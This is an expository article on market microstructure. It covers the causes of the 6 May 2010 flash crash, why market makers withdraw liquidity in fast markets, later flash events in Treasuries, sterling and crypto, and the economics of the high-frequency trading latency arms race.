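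Aldrich and colleagues found that SPY orders on Nasdaq kept responding to E-mini price changes within about 7 or 8 milliseconds until the pause, so a slow or broken connection was probably not the cause. They suspect that arbitrageurs had bought so many futures and sold so many shares that they reached the limits set by the firms that guarantee their trades. If so, arbitrageurs were still fast enough but could not take larger positions. The millisecond link disappeared after the pause and did not return until about 2:55. For about three minutes of the recovery, buyers of SPY paid more than buyers of the E-mini, and the difference reached the equivalent of five index points or more. The pause may have helped futures recover, but it did not restore normal trading between the two markets.

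Ananth Madhavan studied fragmentation, the spread of trading in a single share or fund across many venues. His 2012 study found that measures of fragmentation help explain which securities had extreme price moves, according to CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*. Funds that traded at stub-quote prices tended to have particularly scattered trading. This supports CME's complaint about the stock exchanges and helps explain the absurd prices in some shares and funds. Fragmentation cannot explain the fall in the E-mini, which trades in only one place. It therefore amplified the crash in its second stage, and it would be a weakness even in a slower market.

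### One-sided order flow

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that the order flow had become toxic before the crash. Order flow is toxic to market makers when they keep trading with people who know more than they do, and so buy just before prices fall and sell just before prices rise. Market makers who notice this have good reason to leave the market.

The three economists measured toxicity with VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. They divided trading into buckets with equal numbers of contracts, so that the measure updates faster when trading speeds up. For each bucket, they estimated how many contracts came from aggressive buyers (B) and how many from aggressive sellers (S):

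imbalance = |B − S| / (B + S)

A bucket of 10,000 contracts with 7,000 sales and 3,000 purchases has an imbalance of 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over a set number of recent buckets. According to a summary of the result by Kirilenko and colleagues, VPIN reached abnormal levels in the hours before the crash, which suggests that it could serve as an early warning.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). By their calculation, VPIN reached its record level after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-term price swings. Much of the problem comes from how VPIN separates buying from selling, which it infers from the price change over a short interval, such as a minute. If the price falls sharply, it counts most of that minute's volume as selling. When trading is heavy, a single minute can fill several volume buckets, and all get the same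 lopsided split. VPIN can therefore rise just because volume has risen.

This objection makes VPIN weak evidence for either the trigger or the timing of the crash. Market makers may still have feared that sellers knew something they didn't, whether or not VPIN measured it. In that case, their fast withdrawal would have amplified the crash but would not explain what caused the one-sided selling.

### Delayed prices

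Traders may also have pulled back because they could no longer trust the prices they saw. Aldrich and colleagues found a fault in the consolidated tape, the public feed that combines share trades from across the United States. About 18% of SPY's volume that day came from trades made outside the exchanges. At about 2:42:45, some of these trades began to reach the tape late. Because prices were falling fast, the late reports made the tape jump between current prices and older, higher ones.

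Under the rules at the time, firms had 90 seconds to report such trades before they had to mark them as late. The estimated delay grew steadily and reached 90 seconds at 2:46:18, when the warning labels appeared. For about three and a half minutes before that, a computer reading the feed had no label showing which prices were out of date. On 6 May, SPY's reported price varied by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times. On the other days in the sample, this happened at most once.

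Aldrich and colleagues also question whether CME's five-second pause ended the crash. They observed that prices kept slipping after the E-mini reopened and did not clearly start to rise until about 15 seconds later, when the delayed feed also stopped briefly. CME recorded the E-mini's low in the second the pause began, so any later slide in futures prices must have stayed above that low. The pause may still have helped, partly by giving firms time to catch up with their reports.

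Late reporting could equally have been a symptom of the rush to trade. It began more than a minute after the steep fall, so it more plausibly amplified the crash than triggered it. Its importance depends on which data feeds the trading firms' algorithms used, which outsiders do not know.

A related theory is that HFTs overloaded the exchanges with batches of orders that could not trade. doc.surf's *2010 flash crash* traces this idea to Nanex's data. The E-mini's records give it little support. Aldrich and colleagues found broadly similar message traffic on 6 May 2010 and on 9 August 2011, another tense day with heavy trading but no crash. Overload on the stock exchanges remains possible, since Nanex and others found delays in the New York Stock Exchange's quotes.

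### What the evidence cannot settle

CFTC and SEC staff, Kirilenko and colleagues, and Aldrich and colleagues all describe an unsettled market in which there was more selling than short-term traders could absorb. The sell program is the best-supported trigger, because it started before the steep fall and was about as large as the gap between what long-term traders sold and what they bought. It was probably not enough to cause the crash on its own, since similar sales usually pass without one. The strongest evidence that speed amplified the fall is that, while the order book was thin, fast traders resold what they had bought.

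Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with two high-frequency traders and a third participant who represented everyone else, to try to show how these conditions could combine. When the third participant had half of the turns to act, 53% of the runs ended in a crash. Adding selling pressure modeled on Waddell & Reed's program raised this to 68%. But they had programmed the fast traders to sell after two consecutive price falls, so the result shows that such a chain reaction is possible but doesn't establish that one happened on 6 May.

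Outsiders can check little of this. The account records are confidential, and the CFTC cut off academic access to them after the first results appeared. In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that other researchers were unlikely ever to validate their findings independently. Their records identify the accounts but omit orders that never traded. Aldrich and colleagues bought order-book data that include those orders but do not identify who placed them. Neither dataset can show which firms withdrew their buy orders as the E-mini fell, or why.

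## Why liquidity disappears in fast markets

Trading records show that buy orders vanished from the E-mini's order book on 6 May 2010, but only the firms that had placed them could explain why. CFTC and SEC staff interviewed many of these firms for their September 2010 report. Many said that their systems had stopped automatically because they were programmed to pause after an unusually large price move, a large loss or suspicious data.

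People at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. They considered whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how close the firm was to its limits on holdings and losses, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether their computers could handle the traffic. Because so many kinds of securities were falling together, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number stayed out completely. Others switched to trading by hand, which limited them to a few securities.

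A statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the two agencies' finding that firms called data integrity their "number one concern". It adds that firms earning a fraction of a penny per share do "the rational thing" when they stop trading until they know what has gone wrong. Pausing is rational for each firm separately, but when many firms pause within the same few seconds, each loses the other buyers it was counting on.

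### One market maker's sums

A market maker earns $12.50 a contract from the E-mini's usual quarter-point spread. If the price drops a point while the firm holds a contract, the firm loses $50, or the profit from four such trades. The 12.75-point fall just before CME's five-second pause cost the holder of a single contract $637.50, or the profit from 51 trades.

In a simplified version of the firm's decision, each purchase either earns the spread, *s*, or comes just before a fall that costs *L*. If the chance of a fall is *p*, it pays to keep buying only while

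(1 − *p*) × *s* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *s* / (*s* + *L*)

With a spread of $12.50, the firm can tolerate one bad purchase in five if the possible loss is $50, but fewer than one in fifty if it is $637.50. The firm could instead demand a wider spread. At 6.5 points, the E-mini's widest spread that afternoon, it would earn $325 on a good purchase and could tolerate one bad purchase in three. A market maker that fears a large loss can therefore stay in the market, but it may bid far below the last trade.

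Most of the things the firms worry about raise either *p* or *L*. A market maker can't tell whether a sale is a fund's hedge or comes from people who know of bad news, and if it comes from people who know of bad news, the price will not recover. Late or faulty data add to this danger, because a firm that quotes from an old price will trade mostly with people who have a newer one.

Losses also matter more to a small firm. One high-frequency trader told a conference that such firms might have only $50 million of capital, according to WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*. A firm of that size holding 1,000 E-mini contracts throughout the fall would have lost about $2.8 million, which is nearly 6% of its capital and as much as it earns in spreads on some 230,000 contracts. Firms limit their positions to avoid such losses. A firm that has reached its limit cannot buy more at any price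 and has to sell to make room. It then competes with the sellers it was buying from a moment earlier, as the high-frequency traders did shortly before the E-mini's low.

A less obvious risk for buyers is that exchanges may later cancel their trades. Suppose a share has fallen from $40 to $15. A firm buys it at $15 and resells it a few seconds later at $25, for a profit of $10. That evening the exchanges cancel every trade more than 60% away from the earlier price, as they did after the 2010 crash. The purchase was 62.5% below that price, so it is canceled, while the sale was only 37.5% below and stands. The firm has now sold a share it does not own and has to buy one at about $40, for a loss of $15. A buyer who helps to stop a collapse can therefore lose money even after judging the price correctly.

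No rule made firms accept these risks. According to WatersTechnology, there were about 400 market makers, but even that many give little protection if they all leave for the same reasons.

### What changes when many leave

Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 100 contracts at the best price, and someone sells 600. The ten can absorb the sale with no change in the price. If five have left, the other five buy 500 contracts and the last 100 trade at a lower price. Each firm that left removed only a tenth of the offers to buy at the best price and avoided a possible loss. It had no reason to consider what its exit would cost the seller or the five firms that stayed, which now own contracts worth less than they paid.

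When firms leave, fewer orders also remain in the book, so the next sale will move the price further. This raises *L* and makes buying unprofitable for more of the remaining firms. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that one trader's choice makes the same choice more attractive to others. In Cespa and Vives's *Market Opacity and Fragility* (2025), it arises from poor information about who has been trading. Some investors in their model need to sell at once, and others who arrive later could take the other side. According to a summary in IESE Insight, the later investors help if they understand the first imbalance. If they don't understand it, they hold back or speculate in less helpful ways, and illiquidity leads to more illiquidity. The model implies that clearer information about order flow, or more dealers who are always in the market, would leave people better off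 overall.

Speed makes it more likely that firms withdraw at the same time. If human market makers withdrew at different moments, others would have time to notice the low price and step in. Programs that use the same prices and similar limits can all stop within the same second. They restart only after people at each firm have reviewed what happened, so liquidity returns more slowly than it disappears.

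### The cost of being ready

Even if every market maker stayed, a large seller would need buyers who were already in the market with money to spend. *Liquidity and Market Crashes* (Huang and Wang, 2008) explains why sellers can turn up when those buyers are absent. Its model has market makers, who are always present, and two equal groups of other traders. Shocks to wealth leave some traders in one group too exposed to a share and some in the other not exposed enough. The shocks cancel out, so for every trader who needs to sell there is one who needs to buy. If all of them were in the market, they would trade with each other and the price would not move. But to trade between the beginning and end of the period, each must pay a fixed cost, which represents the expense of following the market and keeping capital free.

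A shock can leave traders wanting to sell more shares than others want to buy. For example, two traders hold 100 shares each, and a shock leaves one with the equivalent of 130 shares and the other with 70. A trader who may be stuck with an unwanted risk becomes more cautious, so both now want 95 shares instead of 100. The first wants to sell 35 and the second wants to buy 25. If a trade must be at least 30 shares to justify the cost of entering the market, only the seller enters. Market makers then have to take all 35 shares, which they will do only at a lower price.

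Neither trader would have entered after a smaller shock. Imbalances in this model are therefore rare but large, and they occur mostly on the selling side. The price drops without any news about the company and later recovers. This pattern resembles the 2010 crash, although the model has no computers and its market makers never leave.

The time scale fits less well. Huang and Wang had in mind crashes with slow recoveries, such as that of October 1987, when companies that thought their own shares were cheap took months to buy them back. In 2010 enough buyers arrived within minutes. The cost of being present can still explain why they were absent at 2:45 p.m., but for most of them that cost must have been attention and preparation, since they evidently had the money.

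The companion paper *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (2008) shows that market forces do not supply the efficient amount of liquidity. A firm that keeps $100 million idle for a sale that comes once a year pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to sellers who get a better price. In the model, making trading cheaper when people need to trade can leave them worse off, because fewer of them prepare in advance. Measures that commit more traders to supplying liquidity can help.

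### One falling share, or many

If market makers fear informed sellers and reaching their position limits, they should supply liquidity more reliably when a single share falls than when the whole market does. A fall in one share costs a diversified firm little, and the firm can hedge by selling other shares, whereas a general fall uses up its capital across many shares at once.

In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied how high-frequency traders (HFTs) behave during sharp price moves, using Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that separated HFTs' trades from everyone else's. They split the trading day into ten-second intervals and focused on the 0.1% with the largest price changes for each share. On average, HFTs traded against these moves, buying from slower traders when the price fell and selling to them when it rose. But when several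 shares made extreme moves at the same time, HFTs took more liquidity than they supplied. The researchers found little evidence that HFTs caused the extreme moves.

Their definition of extreme covers a lot of ordinary trading. A US trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so the top 0.1% averages more than two a day for each stock. Most of these were nothing like the 2010 crash. The result is therefore better evidence of how HFTs behave in everyday turbulence than in a collapse.

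A shorter window also gives a different result. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that in extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, HFTs' net trading made the fall significantly worse, while slower traders helped steady the price. They called the overall evidence ambiguous. Both findings can be right, because a firm that sells in the first second and buys over the next nine would count as a seller in one study and a buyer in the other. Quantpedia describes a similar sequence in later work by Brogaard, Konstantin Sokolov and Jiang Zhang, in which liquidity providers first pull back, then return and end the move.

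*Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines longer falls and firms that had signed contracts to stay in the market. The study used every order for 37 large French shares on the Paris exchange in 2013, labelled by type of trader. It identified falls by dividing the price's recent trend by its recent volatility. This measure detects steady slides that a ten-second test can miss. On 25 June 2013, for example, shares of the engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in about 15 minutes, but no ten-second drop during that slide was larger than a 0.25% drop earlier that morning.

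The method found 148 price falls, which on average lasted 9.5 minutes and reached 1.35%. None set off the exchange's safeguards. Bellia and colleagues then added up each group's purchases and sales at each stage of each fall.

| | One or a few shares falling | Many shares falling |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banks' fast trading on own account | sold early | sold early and midway |
| Investment banks' contracted market makers | bought throughout the fall | sold late in the fall |
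| Specialist HFT firms' contracted market makers | bought, but the evidence is weaker | sold midway |
| Slower traders | bought after the low | bought throughout the fall |

In the general falls, the contracted market makers stepped aside, and those at investment banks also sold aggressively into the few remaining buy orders. Prices then regained an average of 0.78%, about half the lasting loss, compared with 0.33%, about a third of the lasting loss, in the isolated falls. This suggests that prices overshot more when the market makers joined the selling.

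But only 27 falls were in the group that affected many shares, and they all happened on two days. On 17 April 2013, 14 shares fell after the French government announced budget cuts and a weaker growth forecast. On 3 September, 13 fell without any important news that Bellia and colleagues could find. Two days are weak evidence for a general rule, although the results agree with what Brogaard and colleagues found in the United States. The market makers were not simply wrong to sell, since most of the fall was permanent.

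The contract did little to keep firms quoting during a fall. It required a firm to show both a buy and a sell price for 95% of the trading session, but not necessarily at good prices. In a session of eight and a half hours, a firm could be absent for 25 minutes, more than twice the length of a typical fall. It had to quote at the best price for only a small part of the time, and the exchange averaged that over a month.

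The reward was also small. The exchange paid at most 0.0022% of the value of each trade in which the firm had supplied the waiting order, or 11 euro cents on a €5,000 purchase. A 1.35% fall costs the owner of those shares €67.50, as much as the payment on about 600 such purchases. The payment bought extra liquidity in the many hours when it cost little to provide, but Bellia and colleagues note that the contract offered nothing extra for staying in the market during a crisis.

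### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

Even the market for Treasuries, or US government bonds, has had a flash event, though it is one of the largest in the world. On 15 October 2014, Treasury prices rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. The yield on the ten-year bond, which moves opposite to its price, fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. This time traders were rushing to buy, so the missing orders were sell orders.

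Staff of five official bodies, including the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2015), investigated but found no single trigger. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, an hour too early to explain the jump. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, reports that market depth had fallen after those figures while volume surged, as banks and fast trading firms changed how they traded. Investors who had bet on higher interest rates were also closing their positions, which meant buying bonds. A Federal Reserve summary (2015) lists the shifts in investors' mood and positions, along with the thinner order book, as likely contributors.

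The episode shows the difference between leaving a market and staying but offering to trade less. Banks widened their spreads, and for part of the time they showed few or no offers to sell in the market for the bonds themselves. Some firms switched off their automated quoting for a time, according to JD Supra. The specialist high-frequency firms mostly stayed, kept their spreads narrow and supplied most of the remaining quotes, but for smaller amounts. Judged by its spread or its volume, which reached a record that day, the market would have looked fairly healthy, and trading never stopped.

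A market maker can protect itself almost as well by shrinking its orders as by leaving the market. If it cuts its quote from 100 contracts to 10, it can lose only a tenth as much on the next trade, and it keeps earning the spread. For a large buyer, the effect is much the same as if nine in ten firms had left. The high-frequency firms may also have made the record volume in Treasuries less informative. InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015) reports that they submitted orders that canceled each other out, much like the hot-potato trading of 2010.

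Traders in Treasury futures could see only the ten best price levels on each side of the book. The staff noticed that as prices rose, large sell orders waiting further up came into view. Prices turned immediately afterward, at about 9:39, without any exchange halting trading or any official stepping in. The sequence may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect from Cespa and Vives's argument, since the market steadied when traders could see that someone was willing to take the other side.

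### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and regained much of the loss within minutes. It was early morning in Asia, when few people trade sterling. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements investigated and again found no single cause. Dealers were selling pounds to hedge options, and stop-loss orders added to the selling as the price fell. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Bank's description of the event as "a new data point" in a series of such events, which had spread to large markets once thought safe.

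Pauses in futures trading seem to have made things worse. CME automatically paused trading in its sterling futures as the price dropped, but most sterling is traded elsewhere, among banks and trading firms with no central exchange. Many of these firms used the futures price as a guide for their own quotes. When it stopped updating, they could no longer tell what a pound was worth, and some stopped quoting.

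In 2010, by contrast, prices formed in the E-mini itself, and a five-second pause gave buyers time to gather there. A pause in sterling futures could give buyers time to gather in only a small part of the market for pounds, and it left the rest with less information. The pound recovered once firms resumed quoting and buyers reacted to the low price. Nobody can reliably measure how much depth was lost, because the market is spread across many banks and platforms and has no single order book.

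### Crypto, 10 October 2025

Forced sales played a much larger part in the crypto crash of 10 October 2025. The clear trigger was President Trump's threat late that afternoon to impose an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, which pushed down the prices of risky assets. Bitcoin fell more than 10% from its high that day, and many smaller coins fell far more. The steepest part of the fall lasted well under an hour. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of their customers' leveraged positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass.

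A leveraged trader buys with borrowed money, and the exchange sells the position automatically if the trader's own stake becomes too small. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, gives a formula for how far the price must fall before that happens. If λ is the leverage and *m* is the smallest stake that the exchange allows, as a share of the position's value, the first forced sale comes after a fall of

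*B* = (1/λ − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

A trader who puts up $100 and borrows $700 has a leverage of 8. If the exchange requires a stake of at least 5% of the position's value, the price can fall by 7.9% before the exchange sells the position. If it requires 10%, a fall of 2.8% is enough. A stricter requirement protects the lender but forces a sale after a smaller fall, and each forced sale pushes the price toward the next trader's limit.

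Novotny simulated an order book with leveraged traders, trend followers, and market makers who withdraw when prices become volatile. The outcome depended mostly on how other traders priced their waiting orders. When they priced them around a fixed estimate of the asset's true value, there were no forced sales, even at a leverage of 8. When they used the latest price instead, forced sales continued throughout the run, and one side of the book was empty 66% of the time. In earlier work with the same model, the market makers' withdrawal thinned the book but did not start a crisis by itself.

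This result comes from a simulation in which Novotny set how firmly traders believed in the true value, but it helps explain a difference between real markets. A buyer of US shares in 2010 could compare a price of one cent with the company's profits. Many crypto coins have no profits or dividends, so buyers have a harder time knowing when a falling price has become a bargain.

Crypto market makers also had a reason to leave similar to the one that canceled trades created in 2010. When losses from forced sales threatened to exceed their reserves, several exchanges closed other customers' profitable positions to cover the shortfall. If a market maker owned coins and had shorted futures to offset the risk, the exchange could close the short because it was in profit, leaving the firm with coins that were losing value. Firms that expected this had good reason to reduce their quotes beforehand.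 The closures also helped end the cascade by removing positions that the exchanges would otherwise have had to sell into an almost empty order book.

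## The race to trade first

Even on calm days, market makers lose money to latency arbitrage, or sniping, in which rivals trade against their outdated quotes. Firms have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cables and radio towers, partly to snipe other firms' quotes and partly to cancel their own in time.

Suppose the E-mini stands at 1,150 points. In New Jersey, where the big US stock exchanges keep their computers, a market maker offers to buy 100 shares of SPY at $114.99 and to sell 100 at $115.01. The E-mini then jumps to 1,151 in Chicago. SPY is now worth about $115.10, but the offer to sell at $115.01 stays in the book because the news takes about four milliseconds to reach New Jersey, even at the speed of light.

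When it arrives, ten firms see it at the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and nine rivals each send an order to buy at $115.01. If a rival's order is first in the exchange's queue, that rival buys 100 shares at $115.01 each when they are worth $115.10, gaining $9 that the market maker loses. The other eight orders go unfilled, and the cancellation comes too late.

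The ten firms have the same information and react equally fast. The $9 gain exists because the exchange's matching engine processes messages one at a time, so one of the ten has to be first even if all arrive together. The cancellation has a one-in-ten chance of being first.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, called this a flaw in the market's design and proposed that exchanges process orders together in frequent batch auctions. Older theories of market making attribute such losses to private information, but here someone profits from news that everyone has. In slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Budish wrote that such profits "are not supposed to exist in a well-functioning market".

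### Who pays for the race

In the three economists' model, everyone can see what a share is worth, and that value sometimes jumps. Investors arrive at random and trade for their own reasons, such as needing cash. Trading firms choose between posting quotes and sniping, and competition pushes the spread to the level at which both pay equally well:

*a* × *s*/2 = *j* × *G*

On the left, *a* is the rate at which investors arrive, and *s*/2 is half the bid-ask spread, which is what an investor pays on top of the share's true value. On the right, *j* is the rate at which the price jumps, and *G* is the expected gain from sniping a stale quote after a jump. The gain from each jump is its size minus half the spread, or zero if the jump is smaller than half the spread.

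Suppose nine investors a minute each trade 100 shares of SPY, and its value jumps by ten cents once a minute. The two-cent spread in the example then satisfies the equation, because the investors pay $1 each, or $9 in total, and a sniper can make $9 from the jump. With a one-cent spread, the market maker would collect only $4.50 a minute and could lose $9.50 at each jump. With a wider spread, another firm could profitably undercut the market maker.

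The market maker collects $9 a minute from investors and loses $9 in nine jumps out of ten, an average of $8.10 a minute, so it keeps 90 cents. Each of the nine snipers wins one jump in ten and also earns an average of 90 cents a minute. Together the ten firms earn the full $9 a minute that the investors pay, though the investors take no part in the race.

Now suppose that faster equipment costs each firm 60 cents a minute. If nobody buys it, the firms remain evenly matched and each earns 90 cents a minute. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes $8.40 a minute after costs. A firm that stays slow while the other nine are fast makes nothing. Each firm therefore does better by buying, whatever the others do. Once all ten have bought, they are evenly matched again, but each keeps only 30 cents a minute. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes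 this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible choices by each firm leave all of them worse off.

The remaining profit attracts more firms. Once there are 15, each firm's share of the $9 just covers its equipment. If the equipment then halved in price, 30 firms could compete, and their total spending would still be $9 a minute. Investors would pay the same two-cent spread throughout, because the prize depends on how often and how far prices jump, not on how fast the firms are.

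If sniping were impossible, the spread in this simplified market would fall to zero. The model explains why sniping widens spreads, but real market makers also have other risks to cover, so we need data to estimate by how much.

### Seven years of E-mini and SPY prices

Budish and colleagues compared the E-mini with SPY using millisecond records from 2005 to 2011. Over one-minute intervals, the correlation between the two prices was close to 1. In 2011, it was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and about 0.01 over one millisecond. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since news from Chicago cannot reach New Jersey within a millisecond, but it means that nearly every time one price moves, the other is briefly out of date.

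As firms became faster, the prices began to match each other's movements sooner, but the correlation still disappeared at short enough intervals. The typical arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit per opportunity hardly changed, staying at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract. Opportunities were more common when prices were volatile. The economists estimated that this one pair of investments offered about $75 million a year.

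The profit per opportunity stayed steady as the windows shrank, though it should have fallen if competition were reducing the prize. This fits the model, in which more speed changes who wins but not how much there is to win. Hayek's defense of the arbitrageur has only limited force here. The sniper's purchase helps bring SPY's price up to date, but the market maker was already trying to cancel the old quote, so without the sniper the price would have been right a tiny fraction of a second later.

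### The route from Chicago to New Jersey

Traders paid for early news long before computers. In 1865 the financier James Fisk completed a telegraph line to Halifax, Canada, where a fast steamship waited to carry instructions across the Atlantic to bet against Confederate bonds. The story appears in Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, which documents the modern equivalent. Fisk would have known something that traders in London did not, whereas today's firms mostly race one another to trade on the same news.

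The three researchers found each millisecond in which the E-mini's price changed, on 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. They checked how SPY's order book on Nasdaq changed in the 30 milliseconds before and after. On a typical day in February 2012, traders responded to a rise in the E-mini by removing about 400 shares from the sell side and adding about 400 to the buy side in the seventh millisecond after the rise. About a fifth of all trading in SPY was a direct response to the E-mini.

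The response came sooner as firms built better links.

| Link | One-way time (milliseconds) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fiber-optic cables, April 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 | |
| Spread Networks cable, August 2010 | about 6.65 | $300 million |
| Microwave networks, 2011 and 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 | about $8 million each |
| Speed-of-light limit | 3.93 | |

Spread Networks laid a shorter cable than the existing ones. Microwave networks were soon faster, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass. Laughlin and colleagues found licenses for at least 15 such networks, many of them on needlessly indirect routes. They thought a good network could come within 0.1 milliseconds of the limit, the 3.93 milliseconds that light needs to travel between the E-mini and SPY markets. They also saw SPY respond to the E-mini in less time than that. Some algorithms may have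 been predicting the E-mini's next move, or firms may have been sending orders to both markets at an agreed moment.

They estimate that the cable and the towers cost more than $500 million in total, including five years of operation. At Budish and colleagues' rate, five years of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY would bring in about $375 million. The links also served many other trades, so their owners did not necessarily lose money, but we would expect spending on this scale if firms spend much of the profit competing for it.

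### Counting the losers

The total cost of sniping is hard to measure because ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late to change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this by using records of every message to and from the London Stock Exchange, including the replies sent to firms whose attempts had failed. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the data, which cover the 350 largest UK shares on 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and include about 2.2 billion messages.

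The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment, usually within a few hundred microseconds, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the biggest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, this kind of near-coincidence would have happened only about one to four times a day.

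The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds, but the average gap was 79 microseconds because some were much longer. In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive lost because the exchange's internal systems happened to pass on a later one sooner. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

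Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of losses, as one would expect if fast firms are evenly matched and slower ones rarely compete. About 90% of races ended in a trade and 10% in a successful cancellation. The simple version of the model assumes that the market maker is as fast as the firms trying to trade against its stale quotes. But in London the top six firms did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes and had posted only 42% of those quotes. When they traded against quotes from outside the six, the firm or person who had posted the quote usually had little chance of cancelling it in time.

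The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside the races, the winnings came to 0.0053%, or about £5.30 on a trade of £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that investors' cost of trading would be 17% lower if market makers did not have to allow for sniping. They applied the London rate to trading volumes elsewhere and estimated that races were worth nearly $5 billion across the world's stock markets in 2018.

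### Doubts about the $5 billion

Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading at one exchange. They did not adjust for differences between countries, such as how many exchanges trade the same stock, and they left out futures, bonds and currencies, where firms also race. The result depends heavily on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. With windows from 50 microseconds to three milliseconds, the share of London trading in races ranged from 10% to 44%, and the worldwide figure from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

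The study valued each race by comparing the price paid with the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices ten seconds later. By that measure, the winner lost money in 29% of races. Some of these losses reflect later news, but they also mean that not every race was for a sure profit like the one in SPY. About one race in eight seems to have started without outside news, when somebody posted an unusually attractive order.

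Other estimates of the profits from speed are much lower. Bartlett and McCrary (2017), in *A Response to Dolgopolov's Critique of "How Rigged Are Stock Markets?"*, pointed to an SEC settlement with the trading firm Citadel over two of its strategies. Citadel, which had $23 billion in assets, had to give up $5 million in profits. But this figure covers only two strategies at one firm, so it is weak evidence about the whole market.

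Something similar happens in dark pools, which are private trading venues that hide waiting orders and often copy their prices from public exchanges. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research finding that when a copied price was outdated, HFTs were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of trades. Yet Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate that outdated prices in UK dark pools were worth only about £4.2 million a year.

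The industry's total revenue offers a rough check. Laughlin and colleagues quote an analyst who put HFT revenue at $1.8 billion in 2012. At the London rate, sniping profits would have been about $2.7 billion in 2018 at the three largest US exchange groups alone. This is a reason to take the lower end of the range seriously, though it does not refute the $5 billion, because the years differ and estimates of HFT revenue vary widely.

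### Is the spending wasted?

Even if the prize is $5 billion, the waste could be much smaller. Profit that a winning firm keeps is a transfer from investors, and society loses only through the trades that the wider spread deters. The waste is in what firms spend to win, such as the steel, land and engineers' time used to build a second tower beside one that already works. In the model, new firms enter until this spending consumes the whole prize. But six firms win 82% of the races, so some of the prize probably remains as profit, though nobody has published a figure for how much.

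Trading firms argue that speed also helps investors. Headlands Technologies, which takes part in the race, defends it in *Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading* with the example of a market maker in Chicago who buys S&P 500 futures and wants to hedge by selling shares in New York. If the link is slow, share prices may move before the hedge goes through, so the market maker has to charge a wider spread. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) adds that arbitrage and market making clearly make markets more efficient, and that trading on news gets it into prices sooner.

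These benefits come from fast trading in general, and each further cut in delay adds less to them. A market maker with a four-millisecond link can hedge more safely than one whose link takes several seconds. Cutting another ten microseconds hardly changes the risk of a hedge, but it can decide every race. Trading costs followed a similar pattern. They fell a great deal as markets became electronic, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the decline came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

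The harm to small investors is minor, and Aquilina and colleagues write that ordinary households need not worry about it when planning their savings. A pension fund that trades billions of pounds has more reason to care. A market could be wasteful without being unstable, so whether the same speed makes crashes more likely is a separate question.

### Down to nanoseconds

The race has continued since the London study. In 2026 a US appeals court described a delay of 350 microseconds as "a long time for a high-frequency trader", in an opinion published in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026). Bloomberg's *High Frequency Trading Triggers a Showdown Over a London Rooftop* (2025) reports that trading firms in London are in a dispute over a radio on the roof of the stock exchange's data center. The radio sends orders to and from rival exchanges.

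Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of data on CME's Nasdaq-100 futures. The matching engine often handled consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. CME's data feed sends at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds, so during a burst of trading, updates queue up before leaving the exchange. Maciejewski's software takes about one microsecond to update its copy of the order book. He does not settle why orders arrive so close together. Racing is an obvious explanation, but confirming it would require the failed messages.

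At Eurex, a large German derivatives exchange, some firms start to send an order before they have finished reading the news that might justify it. Jonas Ullmann, the exchange's chief operating officer, calls this speculative triggering, as quoted in Global Trading's *The need for speed*. A Eurex presentation explains that the exchange's network switches begin to forward a message as soon as its first bytes arrive, and those bytes hold its place in the queue. A firm can therefore reserve a place by sending the beginning of an order, then decide up to a tenth of a microsecond later what the order should be. Since 2020 Eurex has provided a special address for unwanted messages, to keep them off its trading system.

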